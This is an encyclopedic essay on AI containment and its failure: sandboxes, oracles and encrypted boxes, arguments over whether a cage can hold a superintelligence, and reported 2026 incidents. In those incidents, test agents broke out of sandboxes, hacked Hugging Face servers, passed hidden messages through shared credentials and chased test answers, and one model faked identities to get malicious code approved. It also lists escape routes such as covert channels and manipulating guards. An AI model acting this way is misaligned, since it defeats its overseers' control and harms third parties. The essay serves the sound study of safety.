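# Containing a superintelligent AI, how containment fails, and what an escape would do to the balance of military power

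## What containment means and what counts as failure

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI from affecting the world except through channels that its operators allow. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, also call it "confinement" and "boxing", as do most other writers. AI companies practise a modest form of it whenever they test a model on a computer without internet access. Most of the literature, however, asks whether people could contain a superintelligence, which nobody has yet built.

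The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its current meaning, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. This breadth matters for containment because a superintelligence would be good at hacking, technology research and social manipulation all at once, and each opens a different way out. Babcock and colleagues, working from a list of Bostrom's, write that an AI could use hacking to exploit flaws in software, technology research to find physical side effects of its hardware that it could exploit, and social manipulation to influence the people around it.

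Today's models do not meet the definition, though Sentinel, a forecasting group, expects superhuman AI around 2028. Current models can do many kinds of tasks, and the best can find and exploit unknown security flaws, but their judgment is uneven. In July 2026, test agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers to look for the answers to a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many kept attacking for days after they had the right answer because they had misjudged how the test would be graded.

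All the evidence about containment therefore comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence. A superintelligence could escape any containment setup that a weaker system escaped, but the fact that a setup holds a weaker system is only mild evidence that it would hold a superintelligence.

### What there is to confine

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is more than a single chip's memory can hold, so the operator spreads the weights over many chips in a data centre, and fast cables carry intermediate results between them. The weights do nothing while they sit on a disk. When text comes in, the chips use the weights to process it and generate new text one fragment at a time. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware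 can run the model.

A model produces only text, so the operator adds a second program that lets it edit files or open web pages. This program looks for commands in the model's text, runs them on another computer, and returns the results to the model as more text. The other computer is usually a virtual one in the cloud, with a command shell, a programming language and perhaps a browser. A model that works on a task through a series of such commands is called an agent.

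An operator thus has to guard both the machines that hold the weights and the machine that runs the agent's commands. An agent can break out of the second while its weights stay where they are, so escape here means any access an AI gains or effect it has beyond the limits its operators set, whether or not its weights move. In the strongest form, self-exfiltration, the AI copies its own weights to computers its operators do not control.

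### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on how to confine programs long before there were AI systems that might need confining. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of running an arbitrary program so that it can transmit information to nobody except its caller. In Lampson's example, a customer runs someone else's program, a "service", on confidential data. Engineers at the time knew fairly well how to stop the service from reading or changing the customer's other files, but not how to stop it from passing the data it had legitimately received to its owner. Such a leak generally leaves no trace, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong answers that the customer can use to support a complaint.

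Some of the leaks on his list are crude, such as a file that the owner collects later. In subtler ones, the service encodes data in the bill it sends or uses a covert channel, which is a path that carries information though nobody designed it to.

Lampson found that a program can be confined if it keeps no memory from one run to the next and calls no other program. He called this total isolation and thought it quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls, and innocuous-looking ones can leak information. His relaxed rule lets a confined program call another program if that one is also confined or if the customer trusts it. Security then depends on the trusted programs. Modern AI sandboxes have the same weak point. Agents that write code need to install software packages, so operators provide a trusted service that fetches them, and OpenAI's agents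 reached the internet through such a service in 2026.

Lampson's service is dangerous only as a tool of its owner. Its tricks are written into its code before it runs, and someone outside is waiting to receive what it sends. A program that is itself the adversary can look for new security holes while it runs. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that humans are able to find, but saw no reason to think that any of the products would withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence.

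Containment also has to prevent more than it did for Lampson, who only wanted to stop programs from leaking secrets. An adversarial AI might falsify the tests its developers run on it, tamper with the monitoring, take over more computing power or leave dormant copies of itself in its hardware's firmware. It also doesn't need an accomplice from the start, because it may be able to recruit one of the people guarding it.

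Babcock and colleagues thought operators had one advantage over ordinary defenders of computer systems, because operators decide what the AI learns from and can hide the containment system's design from it. That advantage has shrunk since 2017. Developers now train models on a large part of the public internet, including much about computer security, and an agent that gains internet access can look up the rest.

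### The layers of a cage

The outermost layer is physical. An air gap separates a computer from every outside network. The US cybersecurity agency's glossary (CISA, 2020) adds that no logical connection across the gap may be automated, so in practice a person carries the data over by hand. An air gap blocks the most obvious escape route but leaves others open. Babcock and colleagues point out that it does not protect the integrity of tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware itself from the AI inside.

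A sandbox is a computing environment separated by software from other systems, and usually from the internet. One of the official US definitions in NIST's *Sandbox* describes it as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources except those it has authorisation to use. Engineers can build a sandbox by using a programming language that rules out dangerous operations, having the operating system switch off functions a program does not need, or running the program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of methods so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole sandbox.

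Stacking containment measures is harder for AI than for most software. A large model runs on many machines at once, and the standard tools were made for a single machine. Graphics processors add to the difficulty because their drivers are complicated and need the kind of deep hardware access that a sandbox is meant to block.

A third layer limits what the AI may communicate. The usual proposal is an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions. The strictest version allows only a few yes-or-no answers and shuffles them before anyone reads them, which keeps the AI from composing a persuasive message. But an AI this limited is of little use for most of what people want from AI.

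People form the last layer. A gatekeeper is a person, or another AI, who can grant the confined AI more access. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reduces containment to two questions, whether operators can stop the AI from interacting with the world and whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out. Only a few people need to deal with a confined AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully, but those few would also face the most skilful manipulation. The AI could also manipulate people who do not know they are gatekeepers, such as someone who plugs in a cable or approves a software change without realising what it permits. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported a case from the summer of 2026 in which a model invented identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

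Most designs add tripwires, which monitor the AI and shut it down when they detect something suspicious, such as code running where none should. Tripwires do not confine the AI, but an AI that trips one in a failed escape attempt loses whatever progress it had made.

Each layer makes the AI more expensive, slower or less convenient to use, and Babcock and colleagues sort containment by the size of these drawbacks. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines. Medium containment adds modest overheads, such as specialised hardware or constant outside supervision. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence, and its designers must assume that the AI can use any theoretically possible exploit. Its measures include the shuffled yes-or-no answers, running the AI entirely in encrypted form, and putting its data centre somewhere very hard to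 reach.

Containment today is mostly light. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes separate containers for each test run, with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, and a network boundary whose strictness varied with the task. Babcock and colleagues had already judged that such measures would probably not be enough against a superintelligence. The failures of 2026 confirm that light containment is weak, but they were not a test of heavy containment.

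### Grades of failure

It helps to grade failures by how far the AI's reach extends beyond its containment. The lowest grade is a single effect outside. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused a pre-release model in July 2026 after the model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

Network access is more serious, because it lets the AI keep acting and look for more access. By late May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs had found a flaw in the package service that let them use it to fetch internet pages. Control of outside machines is the next grade up. OpenAI's agents reached it in July, when they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

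Even then, the model's weights had stayed on OpenAI's own hardware. The company could still deactivate and encrypt the model, and it did so, according to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). Alignment researcher Jan Leike's rule of thumb, quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration*, is that for the near future, developers control a model if it is running on their servers.

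Self-exfiltration breaks that rule, and so far the examples come from the laboratory. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, showed that models could break into a vulnerable machine, copy a set of weights onto it and start a working replica there. The most successful model did so in 81 per cent of attempts. The machines were vulnerable by design and the researchers told the models to replicate, so the test measured the models' ability to replicate, not their inclination. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, only the Qwen models copied themselves, while Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, copied those of Qwen, a freely downloadable model.

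The highest grade is survival beyond recall, when the operators can no longer find and stop every copy. No AI has done this. The nearest analogue is the computer worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that defenders can halt a traditional worm such as WannaCry by patching the particular flaws it relies on. Their study shows that AI agents make possible a worm that works out a new attack for each target, and patching particular flaws would not stop such a worm. Leike thinks the escape of a model's weights would probably be irreversible because copies are easy to make and hard to track down.

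Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly writes that AIs have already broken into other systems and out of sandboxes, while full escape remains hypothetical but perhaps near. These grades measure how far an AI gets, without accounting for harm. An AI that stays contained but talks one official into a disastrous decision could do more damage than an escaped copy on a rented server. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers both harm and correctability. At its fifth and highest level, the harm is large-scale and corrective measures no longer work.

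### Broken, unclosed and opened cages

News reports tend to call all of these events escapes, although they involved different kinds of failure. Sometimes an AI breaks a barrier that was in place and switched on. This is what happened in the main part of OpenAI's July incident, where the test gave the agents no direct internet access and they got it through a previously unknown vulnerability.

In other cases, a prohibition existed but no barrier enforced it. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation from one another, but it had given them shared credentials for the package service. The agents used those credentials to leave each other messages, without having to exploit a vulnerability.

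Operators also open cages on purpose, usually for good reasons. OpenAI gave some training runs web access because the tasks called for it, and during one of them an agent used a Hugging Face user's credential that it had found exposed online. A gatekeeper also opens the cage on purpose when he releases an AI out of conviction or because it has persuaded him. A broken cage is evidence of how strong barriers are against a given AI. Stronger barriers would not have helped in the other cases, which are mainly evidence about the people and companies in charge of the barriers.

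Opinion on containing a superintelligence divides roughly three ways. Some think nothing humans build will contain one, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Others, including Babcock and colleagues, accept that containment is no long-term solution but think it can last long enough for researchers to test AIs and learn to make them safe without it. A third group regards escape as an ordinary problem of engineering and institutions. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* are close to this view, and worry more about criminals using AI agents than about an AI getting out of control on its own.

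## The case that no cage built by humans will hold

Vinge shares this position with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They differ in how much they claim. Yampolskiy, who wants a proof of impossibility, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI or contain powerful systems. He relies partly on a proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

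Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He concedes at the start that he is not arguing that anything is impossible in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He argues that they won't manage it in time and on the first serious try, and that a failure may leave nobody alive to try again. He thinks containment can only work on relatively weak AIs.

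This practical version is easier to defend than the claim that every conceivable cage must fail. It requires only that any cage people are likely to build and use will have a hole that a superintelligence can find. Four arguments support it, based on speed, asymmetry, ignorance and use.

### A prisoner with more time than its guards

Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* partly in answer to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, he wrote, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

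The argument rests on three premises: the AI thinks far faster than its guards, the guards act on some of what it tells them, and with enough thought it will find a message that gets them to release it. If all three hold, the AI escapes after what is, for the guards, a short time. If it thinks a million times faster than they do, it has about 11.6 days of thought for each second of theirs, almost two years while a guard spends a minute reading a message, and about 900 years during an eight-hour shift.

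However, more time to think does not by itself give a prisoner more evidence. If it can learn about its guards only from their replies, it will spend most of those centuries waiting, and it cannot hurry an experiment that takes place outside. Vinge himself called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone was worth much. He suggested that a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to any human insight. By "strong superhumanity" he meant a mind of a different quality, which he found hard to describe.

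Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) in effect argues that a superintelligence could learn enough to escape from very little evidence. Humanity plays the part of the contained AI, and slow-witted beings outside our universe send it pictures by making stars flicker, one bit a second. Scientists have ten years to study each picture and work out much of the aliens' physics from the first few. Their descendants learn the aliens' psychology, talk them into granting internet access and escape. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a speed advantage of roughly sixty billion to one. Yudkowsky grants that there is a theoretical limit to how much can be learned from evidence, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks the limit is so far above anything humans have achieved that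 it offers little comfort.

The prisoner in the story gets generous access to the outside world, first through informative pictures, then a conversation, then a network connection. The story illustrates what a fast mind might do with that much access, but we can't infer much from it about an AI that answers one yes-or-no question a week.

The argument from speed also applies to AIs that are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. Current models already have a modest form of this advantage, because they read and write much faster than people and an operator can run thousands of copies at once. Operators could reduce the advantage by using other AIs as guards, but then they would have to trust those AIs.

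### One hole is enough

A superintelligent AI needs only one way out of its cage, so its builders have to close every route through hardware, software and people. People who build complex systems never find all the flaws in them, so an AI that can keep looking will get out sooner or later. Roman Yampolskiy makes this argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), where he concedes that defenders can keep up for a while but not indefinitely. He compares a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to be the most complex software ever written, have no bugs on the first try and stay free of them for a hundred years or more. The victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password, but Yampolskiy expects no second chance with a superintelligence.

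Human burglars and hackers benefit from the same asymmetry, so this argument holds for any capable attacker. The vulnerabilities that Babcock and colleagues found in sandboxing products support the premise about undiscovered flaws. The argument is weaker in moving from a flaw to an escape, because an AI in a cage with several layers usually needs a chain of flaws and has to find them without setting off an alarm. Good monitoring partly reverses the asymmetry, since a single working tripwire is enough to catch the AI.

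Yampolskiy generalises the point into what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, which holds that every security system will eventually fail, and that one that hasn't failed yet just needs more time. No observation could refute this, because a cage that has held so far could still fail later. Putting numbers to the thesis makes it more definite.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Suppose an AI has a 0.1% chance of escaping on any given day. This figure is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real one. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n days is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the daily chance. That is 3% over a month and about 67% over three years (1,095 days), passing 50% after 693 days. To keep the three-year risk below 1%, the operators would have to reduce the daily chance to about one in 109,000.

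Independence here means that the operators learn nothing from a day without an escape, so the chance is still 0.1% a day after years without one. In reality the AI faces the same cage every day, so the days are not independent. Suppose the operators think it equally likely that the cage has no usable hole and that it has one the AI has a 0.2% chance of finding each day. The chance of escape on the first day is 0.1%, as before, but the three-year risk is now 44%, because a cage without a hole never fails. After three years without an escape, the operators could also lower their estimate of the daily chance to about 0.02%. In the extreme case, where a cage fails on the first day or never, the total risk stays at 0.1% however long the AI is held.

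Other departures from independence make matters worse. If operators keep replacing the AI with a more capable one and the daily chance of failure doubles each year, the three-year risk rises to 92%. Quiet days are also poor evidence that the cage is secure, because a patient AI may be waiting for a plan that is sure to work. But if the operators repaired the cage fast enough to halve the daily chance every year, the total risk would never exceed about 52%, however long they ran the AI. Eventual failure is certain only if the sum of the daily chances over all future days grows without limit, as Yampolskiy's thesis assumes.

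More laboratories mean more chances for an AI to escape. If five laboratories each run an AI with a 0.1% daily chance of escaping, and the laboratories' risks are also independent of each other, the risk of at least one escape within three years is 99.6%. If all five relied on the same software and failed on the same day, the risk would be 67%, but five AIs would escape together. A single careless laboratory with a daily chance of 1% would have a 97% risk of an escape within one year, however secure the others were. This is the most troubling part of the calculation, because a laboratory can improve its own cage but not its competitors'.

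These probabilities of escape are also probabilities of disaster only if nobody can stop the AI once it has escaped. That may be true of a superintelligence, but OpenAI could still shut down the agents that escaped there in 2026.

### Attacks the builders cannot conceive

People can block only the escape routes they have thought of. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or sharply predict what it can and cannot do. This property depends on the domain. A novice cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

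In a stronger form of the idea, which Yudkowsky calls *strong uncontainability*, people would not recognise that a strategy works even if they saw it. He imagines asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. They might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, and even an exact blueprint would not convince them that it works, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that they have never heard of. The argument is that builders can block only attacks that their understanding of the world lets them foresee or rule out, and that a superintelligence would understand more than they do, so some of its attacks would meet no barrier.

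Some examples need no new physics. *real is rich*, another of Yudkowsky's short articles, lists ways to win a real game of chess, including bribing the referees, drugging the opponent and forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio that reaches a nearby wireless network. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy mentions an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. People have thought of these methods and can guard against them, but Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy take them as a sign that there are others no one has thought of.

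The argument covers both unknown software flaws and unknown physics, which need separate treatment. Any capable attacker can exploit a software flaw that the builders missed, and current AIs do so. Exploiting unknown physics would take a mind well beyond ours, and the evidence that it could happen is a historical analogy. But people today know far more physics than people did in the 10th century, and *strong uncontainability* itself gives examples of limits that look firm. However intelligent an agent is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A confined AI would also have to exploit any new physics through what it controls, which in a data centre is mostly the electrical activity of chips.

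The human mind is a more plausible source of surprises than physics. *AGI Ruin* cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how poorly people understand the mind, and concludes that human operators "are not secure systems".

Yudkowsky's probability estimates express less confidence than his conclusions do. *real is rich* proposes a probability of at least one third that a superintelligence is uncontainable if its options are any more complicated than those of an oracle that reports which mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms. *strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in a sandbox without rich output channels is closer to 20% or 80%. Both are judgments made without calculation, and both are compatible with a fair chance that a very restrictive cage would hold.

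### An output that changes something

Yudkowsky and Soares see a more basic problem with restrictive cages. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world, for example by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete. Such an AI would be safe, but nobody could use it to cure cancer or invent anything.

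Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who will build new technology from its instructions. People want a superintelligence for what they cannot work out themselves, so Alice will have to do many things she does not fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she then acts as the AI's arms and legs. She can follow her orders faithfully and still carry out a plan whose effects only the AI foresees, so their argument does not depend on the AI persuading her to betray her employers. They think it probably could, however, and Yudkowsky once talked a person playing the gatekeeper into letting him out in a role-play. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

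Testing an AI also counts as using it in this sense. Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that an AI can manipulate the people who inspect its outputs. Developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but he fears that a future system could already be dangerous during the test.

The strength of this argument depends on whether people can check the AI's outputs. They can usually review a weaker AI's work if they take the time, so the argument is compelling only for outputs beyond human understanding. Even a superintelligence could produce some outputs that are hard to find but easy to check. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, regardless of who wrote it, and engineers can confirm a reported software flaw by reproducing it. For such tasks, a narrow channel might be useful and fairly safe. Designs for new organisms or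 machines are harder to check because their effects depend on the whole environment in which people use them.

*AGI Ruin* answers that no output people can fully check would be powerful enough to stop a less careful developer from building an unrestricted AI some months later. Vinge similarly argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly inferior to its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favour the rivals. However, this is a different claim from the one that no cage will hold. On both arguments, a strict enough cage might hold but would not do enough good.

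### Whether intelligence can make a hole

The arguments from speed, asymmetry and ignorance all assume that the cage has a hole. Intelligence helps an AI find a hole but cannot create one. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a competent opponent, and a program in Lampson's total isolation has nowhere to send its data, however clever it is. The chance of escape is the chance that a usable hole exists multiplied by the chance that the AI finds it. Greater intelligence can raise the second number towards one but does not change the first. If there is a 60% chance that a cage has a hole, even an all-knowing AI has only a 60% chance of escaping. People can be holes too, so an AI that persuades a technician to connect a cable has used a hole that existed as soon as the technician could read its messages.

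Yudkowsky accepts the example of tic-tac-toe but replies that nobody can know that a real cage has no hole. *Rich domain* ranks domains on a scale from tic-tac-toe as pure logic, through the game played in the real world, the human brain and the internet, to the real world as a whole. The further along the scale a domain is, the less people can place absolute limits on what might happen in it. A working data centre, with its staff, power lines and suppliers, is near the far end. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that a cage is sound, but it does not show that the cage has a hole.

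Another reply comes from Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which asks developers to assume that their AI suddenly knows everything and can do anything, and to treat any harm that would follow as a bug. If NASA learned that a rare alignment of planets would make its software blow up a rocket, its engineers would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a century. By the same reasoning, an AI that searches for a way past its safeguards is already faulty, even if the search is bound to fail. Physical barriers, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, are a second line of defence. This is sound engineering advice, but it gives no reason to think the barriers would fail. It makes the AI's aims the main concern, and Yudkowsky expects most aims to give an AI a reason to get out.

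Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification that the OpenAI escape of 2026 confirmed his early prediction that AI would escape from any confinement. However, the agents faced only light containment, so their escape does not show that stronger containment would fail. He also told Info-Tech, a research firm, that one of his arguments might be mistaken. He does see some value in confinement. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), he proposed a stricter confinement protocol that he hoped might delay the harm, and fifteen years later he still said that boxing an AI "buys you time".

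## The case that a cage can hold long enough to be useful

Babcock and colleagues answer Vinge and Yudkowsky by treating containment as a tool for testing an AI while its developers work on making it safe without a cage. They hope for an AI that learns what people value, acts on it, and helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. Developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try, so they need somewhere to make mistakes. Other researchers also want to get limited work out of a confined AI. Most of them expect a cage to hold only for a while and only against an AI of limited ability, though the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano designed theirs for a superintelligence. Nobody has been able to test any of these designs on a superintelligence.

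### A simulated world with no news of ours

In 2010 Chalmers proposed that developers first create advanced AIs inside a simulated world. An AI could do as it liked there, because it could not affect the real world under the simulation's laws. The developers would watch it in many environments and then decide whether to let it out.

He thought a fully leakproof version was pointless because an AI is useless unless it has some effect on people, and merely observing the simulation lets information out. The people who observe it also control the exit. An AI that can talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure, and a superintelligent one could work out which messages would get it released. Even without talking to them, a superintelligent AI with access to human writing could learn enough psychology to behave in whatever way would make its observers open the exit.

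Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. The makers would tell the AI nothing about people, never speak to it, and remove any quirk of its world that hints at a designer. He expected a superintelligence to get out anyway, since it might find hints they had missed or plan for the mere possibility that designers exist. But he thought it reasonable to expect that, at least initially, people could observe AIs at or somewhat above human level without giving them control. The makers could leave a dangerous AI in isolation or slow it down. They could allow a promising one limited communication first and a connection to the outside world later.

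The main drawback is the computing power needed, which would be enormous for anything like a whole physical world. Chalmers describes a version that needs less, in which the simulated world has a simple physics and the AI's mind runs outside it. This also makes it harder for the AI to tamper with its own code, because it would never find its brain, however closely it examined its body.

Today's language models are trained on text about people, computers and AI containment before anyone puts them in a sandbox, so Chalmers's scheme would require a different way of making AI. Babcock and colleagues also point out that an AI needs information about human preferences to learn human values, and that the same information would help it manipulate people. Most designs restrict an AI's output, but *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* proposes restricting what the AI can know, which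 it calls "input boxing", by controlling the number of bits of information the AI has about its environment.

### Oracles that gain nothing from being read

In their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI. An oracle could bribe or blackmail its users, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. *Oracle AI* also records the objection that an oracle is not passive, because it has to search a huge number of possible beliefs for the few that are correct.

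In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would free it. They try to remove either its reason to give that output or its ability to do so.

The first approach is a counterfactual oracle, an AI that earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose the operators ask what profit a company will make next year. A random device hides the answer in, say, one case out of a hundred. An automated system then waits a year, compares the prediction with the actual profit and rewards the AI for accuracy. In the other 99 cases, the operators switch the AI off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. The AI therefore earns nothing for an answer that persuades its readers to release it, and its best strategy is to answer as if nobody will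 read what it writes.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the actual profit and o is the predicted profit. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the expected value of F. Because the reward is 0 whenever someone sees the answer, the AI reports the profit it expects if nobody sees it.

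This also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a very simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. If it became public, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have predicted 10.5, and the company would then have earned 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what the companies would earn if its predictions stayed hidden. People who ask about future dangers want this kind of prediction, since *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a good warning should prevent what it predicts.

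The experiment illustrates the incentive, but the network was too small to manipulate anyone. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) supports the reasoning more generally. In its analysis, the AI no longer has an incentive to influence the actual world because that world no longer affects its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the design has drawbacks. The scoring system must be impossible to manipulate, and it can score only questions with a precisely measurable outcome. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment even when they haven't seen the oracle's answer. When that answer is hidden, they also can't put the question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which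 answers go unread only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning, so the operators can read every real answer.

### Ten bits per question

The second approach is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers its operators have approved. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a question with 1,024 possible answers. Choosing one conveys 10 bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices (2^10 = 1,024).

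An answer chosen from 1,024 options carries only 10 bits. A letter of plain text takes 8 bits, so the AI cannot spell even a two-letter word in one answer, let alone argue, threaten or send a computer program. If the AI has two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, it would need 1.6 trillion answers to send out a copy of itself, which would take about 51,000 years at one answer a second. The operators can also read all 1,024 options before they ask the question and delete any that look dangerous.

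The AI can still choose a harmful answer. If the answers are drug molecules, it can pick one whose side effects appear only after ten years. If only one item on the list leads to an outcome that serves the AI's goals, a random choice would pick that item once in 1,024 times, but the AI can pick it every time. Limiting the number of bits also doesn't limit what people do with the answer, and a single bit could start a war if the question were whether to launch missiles. Some predictions come true because the oracle makes them, as when it names a share that will rise and investors then buy it. The operators also have to count unofficial channels, such as the timing of a reply. If the AI could choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments to reply, each reply would carry 20 bits instead of 10.

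Over n questions, the AI can send up to 10n bits, and the number of possible sequences of answers is 1,024^n.

| Questions | Bits in total | Equivalent in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 letter |
| 100 | 1,000 | 125 letters |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 200 words |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | about 200,000 words |

If each answer is one of 1,024 options, two answers can combine in 1,048,576 ways and three in more than a billion, so people soon can't read every combination in advance. After 800 answers, the AI could have sent a 1,000-byte program, though somebody would still have to put the pieces together and run it.

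These totals are upper limits, and checking the answers can lower them. If only one of the 1,024 answers is correct and the operators can verify it, the AI's only choice is whether to give it. If four answers are equally good, the AI has 2 bits of freedom. A thousand verified answers are therefore much safer than a thousand pieces of advice that people can't check.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show how splitting an answer between oracles can go wrong without verification. Suppose the operators consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, and get a 10-bit answer by asking each of two oracles for half. If the operators can judge the halves only together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if it leads to their release. The operators avoid this if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

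A single oracle could do the same over a series of questions, so the design requires it to care only about the reward for its next answer. The counterfactual oracle must also care only about the reward its designers defined. Both designs depend on the AI's aims as well as its cage, and an AI that picked up some other aim in training might still try to get out.

### Thinking under encryption

Christiano proposed a stricter cage in 2010. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes it as a way to extract a friendly AI from an unfriendly one. The cage uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

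The operators encrypt the AI and run it encrypted. The AI can study whatever data they give it, but the computer that runs it handles only numbers that look random to anyone without the secret key. The AI writes its answer in encrypted form, and the operators then destroy the AI. A checking program, also encrypted, tests the answer, and the operators decrypt a single bit showing whether it passed. In Christiano's main example, the answer is the code of a new AI, and the test is whether that AI is certifiably friendly. If it passes, the operators run the new AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only its output.

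The encryption is meant to stop attacks through the hardware, such as signals sent by radio interference or a cooling fan. If an AI could produce any detectable effect of this kind, observers could use it to tell one encrypted program from another, which would mean the AI had broken the encryption.

Christiano conceded that the known encryption methods were very inefficient and rested on new mathematical assumptions. A computer that uses the secret key might also leak traces of it as radiation. Above all, the scheme needs an automatic test, and he thought certifying an AI as friendly was probably incredibly difficult. It would be easier to use the box for a problem with one verifiably correct answer. If several answers were correct, the AI would gain some influence by choosing among them.

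The AI might also refuse to cooperate. A follow-up essay, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines a genie that wants to destroy human civilisation and can speak only through a filter. The filter can do anything its owner wants to the genie's messages, but it cannot make the genie help. The encrypted box remains largely an idea. The project described in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* began in September 2023 and was still at the planning stage four months later.

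### A container for tests

Most developers would use a cage for testing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical, highly capable AI that learns to play Super Mario for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside such a game. The AI might do the same, then break out of the program that simulates the game console, because each step raises its score. It would then be running code on a server, where it might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores. Developers need tests to find out whether an AI would behave like this, but they cannot know beforehand that the tests are safe.

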